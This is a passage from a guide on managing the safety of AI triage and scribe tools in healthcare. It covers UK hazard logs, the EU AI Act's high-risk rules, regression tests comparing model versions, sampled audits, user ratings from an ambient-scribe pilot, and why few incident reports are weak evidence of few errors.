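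The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that scribes identify, interpret and prioritise what people say as well as transcribing it. It also pointed out that suppliers previously had to register as makers of Class I devices, the lowest class, to appear on the NHS list of suppliers. The RCP is right about the hazard, since a summary that omits an allergy can kill a patient however the maker describes the product. But the old requirement gave little protection, because British rules require an outside body to certify a device only if it is in Class IIa or above.

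DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply whether or not the product is a medical device, so the clinic needs a hazard log. Its triage model determines how long a patient waits, which goes beyond summarising, so the clinic should also ask the supplier for the model's regulatory status and the reasoning behind it.

### The European Union's AI Act

A similar clinic in the EU also has to consider the AI Act. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical help, and triaging emergency patients. Another entry covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

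Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- estimate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse;
- take account of what monitoring reveals after the system is on the market;
- reduce the risks through design first, then through other safeguards, information and training;
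- test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

A good hazard log would supply much of this. The organisation that uses the system has separate duties, such as following the instructions, assigning trained people to oversee it and reporting serious incidents.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

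Several text-processing tools may fall outside Annex III. One is a scribe that only writes notes, since it does not triage anyone. The railway office's model is probably outside too, even though a wrong entry could kill a crew, because the infrastructure category lists road traffic but not railways. Lawyers could disagree about whether the clinic's model is an emergency triage system, because it picks out emergencies but does so from a general practice's messages.

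The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. A supplier would have a weak case for claiming this exemption for a model that sorts messages for a nurse if the nurse reads the routine queue two days later, because the sorting then largely determines the care. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, and EU data protection law counts the automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling.

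### What reopens the analysis

A change can invalidate the evidence in the hazard log even if nobody has made a mistake. The table lists the events after which the team should revisit the log.

| Event | Example | What the team checks again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier moves the clinic to a newer release | All error rates, and any safeguard that relies on the same model |
| Changed prompt or template | Somebody adds "keep summaries under 40 words" | Omissions, and the nurse's ability to find them |
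| New group of users | The clinic opens the portal to parents writing about children | The list of hazards, the danger signs in the rule check, and error rates for the new group |
| New kind of source text | Patients begin to dictate messages or forward hospital letters | Failure modes such as misheard words, details from old letters and embedded instructions |
| Use beyond the intended purpose | Nurses start to send the model's summary to patients as advice | The whole analysis, and whether the product is now a medical device |
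| Change around the model | The clinic stops reading the routine queue on Sundays | Every entry that counts that reading as a safeguard |

The clinic may not hear about some of these changes, because a supplier can replace a model without changing anything on the screen. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to the boards of NHS organisations, NHS England and the MHRA ask for contracts that let the organisations monitor performance and manage changes, including "at AI model update milestones". The clinic could require four weeks' notice of a new version and the right to stay on the old one while it tests. It could also store the model version with every output record, which would reveal an unannounced replacement.

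Users can take a tool beyond its intended purpose without any change to the software. NHS England warns that users can give a scribe free-text instructions and get it to do things nobody planned, such as giving feedback on a practitioner's performance. A doctor who types "list anything I should have asked" is using a note-writing tool as something closer to a clinical adviser. The safety officer can find such uses by reading a sample of the instructions that staff enter.

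Not every change requires a full analysis. Rerunning the tests may be enough after correcting a spelling in the prompt. A new model does not change the severity grades, so the team can concentrate on likelihood and safeguards.

### A regression test built from the log

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that worked before. Its test cases come from the hazard log, because each cause in an entry describes a kind of text the model has to process correctly. For the entry above, the clinic needs long messages with the symptom in the last line and messages in which patients play down their symptoms. It also needs ordinary routine messages, to detect over-triage. The railway office would include "Saturday night, 00:30", the email thread with the late change of line, and the job that may overrun to 05:00.

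The clinic then runs the old and new versions on the same messages and compares the answers one by one. Suppose it uses the 600 urgent messages from the log's evidence row and gets these results:

| | New version correct | New version under-triages |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 581 | 7 |
| Old version under-triages | 10 | 2 |

The old version under-triages 12 messages and the new one 9, but this is almost no evidence that the new version is better. Only the 17 messages on which the versions' results differ are relevant to the comparison. Of these, the old version under-triages 10 and the new version 7. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 63% of the time.

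The clinic should pay more attention to the seven new errors than to the total. A nurse should read each one and check whether they have anything in common. If five of them came from patients who write in a second language, the new version may have moved the danger to that group. The clinic should decide before the test which errors would block a release, because a team that has already promised staff the new version will find reasons to excuse its errors.

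Answers can vary between runs, so the clinic should run each message several times and count an urgent message as failed if any run rates it too low. It should also withhold some messages from the people who edit the prompt, because they will adjust it until the known cases pass. Only unseen cases can show whether the improvement extends to other messages.

Testing the model alone would miss the portal's misfiled replies. The clinic can check for them by sending a few marked test messages through the whole workflow, including a reply to an old routine message, and confirming that each reaches the right queue in time.

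### Sampled audits

After the release, the clinic needs evidence from real use. NHS England tells organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and to compare reported figures with observed ones. The obvious method is to have a nurse reread a random sample of messages and judge whether each was given the right urgency.

Random sampling is slow to detect rare errors. The clinic's model under-triages about one message in 5,000. A nurse who rereads 200 random messages a month has a 62% chance of finding no such error in a year. Even if a new version makes the error five times as common, she has a 55% chance of finding none in the first three months.

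The clinic can improve its chances of finding errors by looking where they are more likely. It could reread all messages rated routine that are unusually long or mention the chest, breathing or vision, and check the records of patients who went to an emergency department within three days of a routine rating. It should also check a smaller random sample of messages to estimate the overall error rate.

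Audits also need the source text. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a medical group in Hawaii in which the supplier kept recordings and transcripts for 30 days. After that, an auditor could no longer check what a note had left out.

### Ratings and corrections by users

User feedback can cover only a small share of a system's output. In the same pilot, 79 doctors and other providers used the scribe to produce more than 25,600 notes over three months, but the safety assessment relied on their ratings of 494, about 2%. They rated 12 of these (2.4%) "not at all" accurate and 14 (2.8%) "not at all" thorough. If the rated notes were typical, the whole pilot would have produced about 600 notes in the lowest category for accuracy. But they may not have been typical, because busy users may skip the rating when a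 note is bad or when it is unremarkable.

The providers reported that 83.6% of the notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. This figure measures how much editing the notes needed more than how dangerous their errors were. Notes by frequent users averaged 6,121 characters, so a quarter of a note is about 1,500 characters, but a dangerous omission such as a missing allergy can be corrected in one line. Providers also won't notice that a note omits a patient's remark if they have forgotten it themselves.

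Users' reports suggested that the tool saved more time than the computer's records showed. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 providers said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only 6 did. The record system showed frequent users spending an average of 3.6 fewer minutes a day on this work, a difference that could be due to chance. Harvey and colleagues note that the two figures cover different groups, but the gap is large enough to justify also checking users' reports of accuracy against an independent audit.

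Reviewers' corrections are useful if the software records which field changed and its original value. Ten corrections from "routine" to "emergency" in a week matter far more than a hundred changes of wording. If corrections become rarer, planting errors can test whether nurses are still reading closely.

### Why few reports do not show few errors

Someone can report an error only after noticing it, connecting it with the record and finding time to fill in a form. A nurse who reads a summary that omits the patient's tight chest sees nothing to report. If the patient later has a heart attack, the hospital may never learn that the patient had mentioned the symptom in a portal message.

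With its safeguards, the clinic expects to miss two under-triaged patients a year. In the comparison mentioned earlier, reporting systems detected about 6% of adverse events in hospitals. By a rough calculation, the clinic would receive no reports in about 89% of years at that rate. If both safeguards stopped working and it missed all 40 patients, it would still receive only two or three reports a year. The detection rate for portal messages could be higher or lower, but either way a lack of reports is weak evidence that the safeguards are working.

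Near misses can give earlier warning than injuries because they are more common and people may be less afraid to report them. A nurse who finds an emergency in the routine queue should be able to flag it with one click, without leaving the message. The safety officer then links the report to a log entry, or opens a new one if none fits. In England, the clinic should also send reports to the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service and, if the product is a medical device, to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme.

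England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body is examining hospitals' use of AI scribes, and its report is expected in summer 2027, according to MedDeviceGuide's *MHRA ambient voice technology (AVT) AI scribe medical device qualification guide*. Organisations may be able to learn from the findings.

The clinic should decide in advance how it will respond to serious errors by the model. It could reopen the hazard log entry after one confirmed emergency in the routine queue, and switch the model off after a second within three months until the team has found the cause. Nurses would then read all messages in order of arrival, so the clinic has to keep enough staff, with enough practice in the old procedure, to do that at a day's notice.
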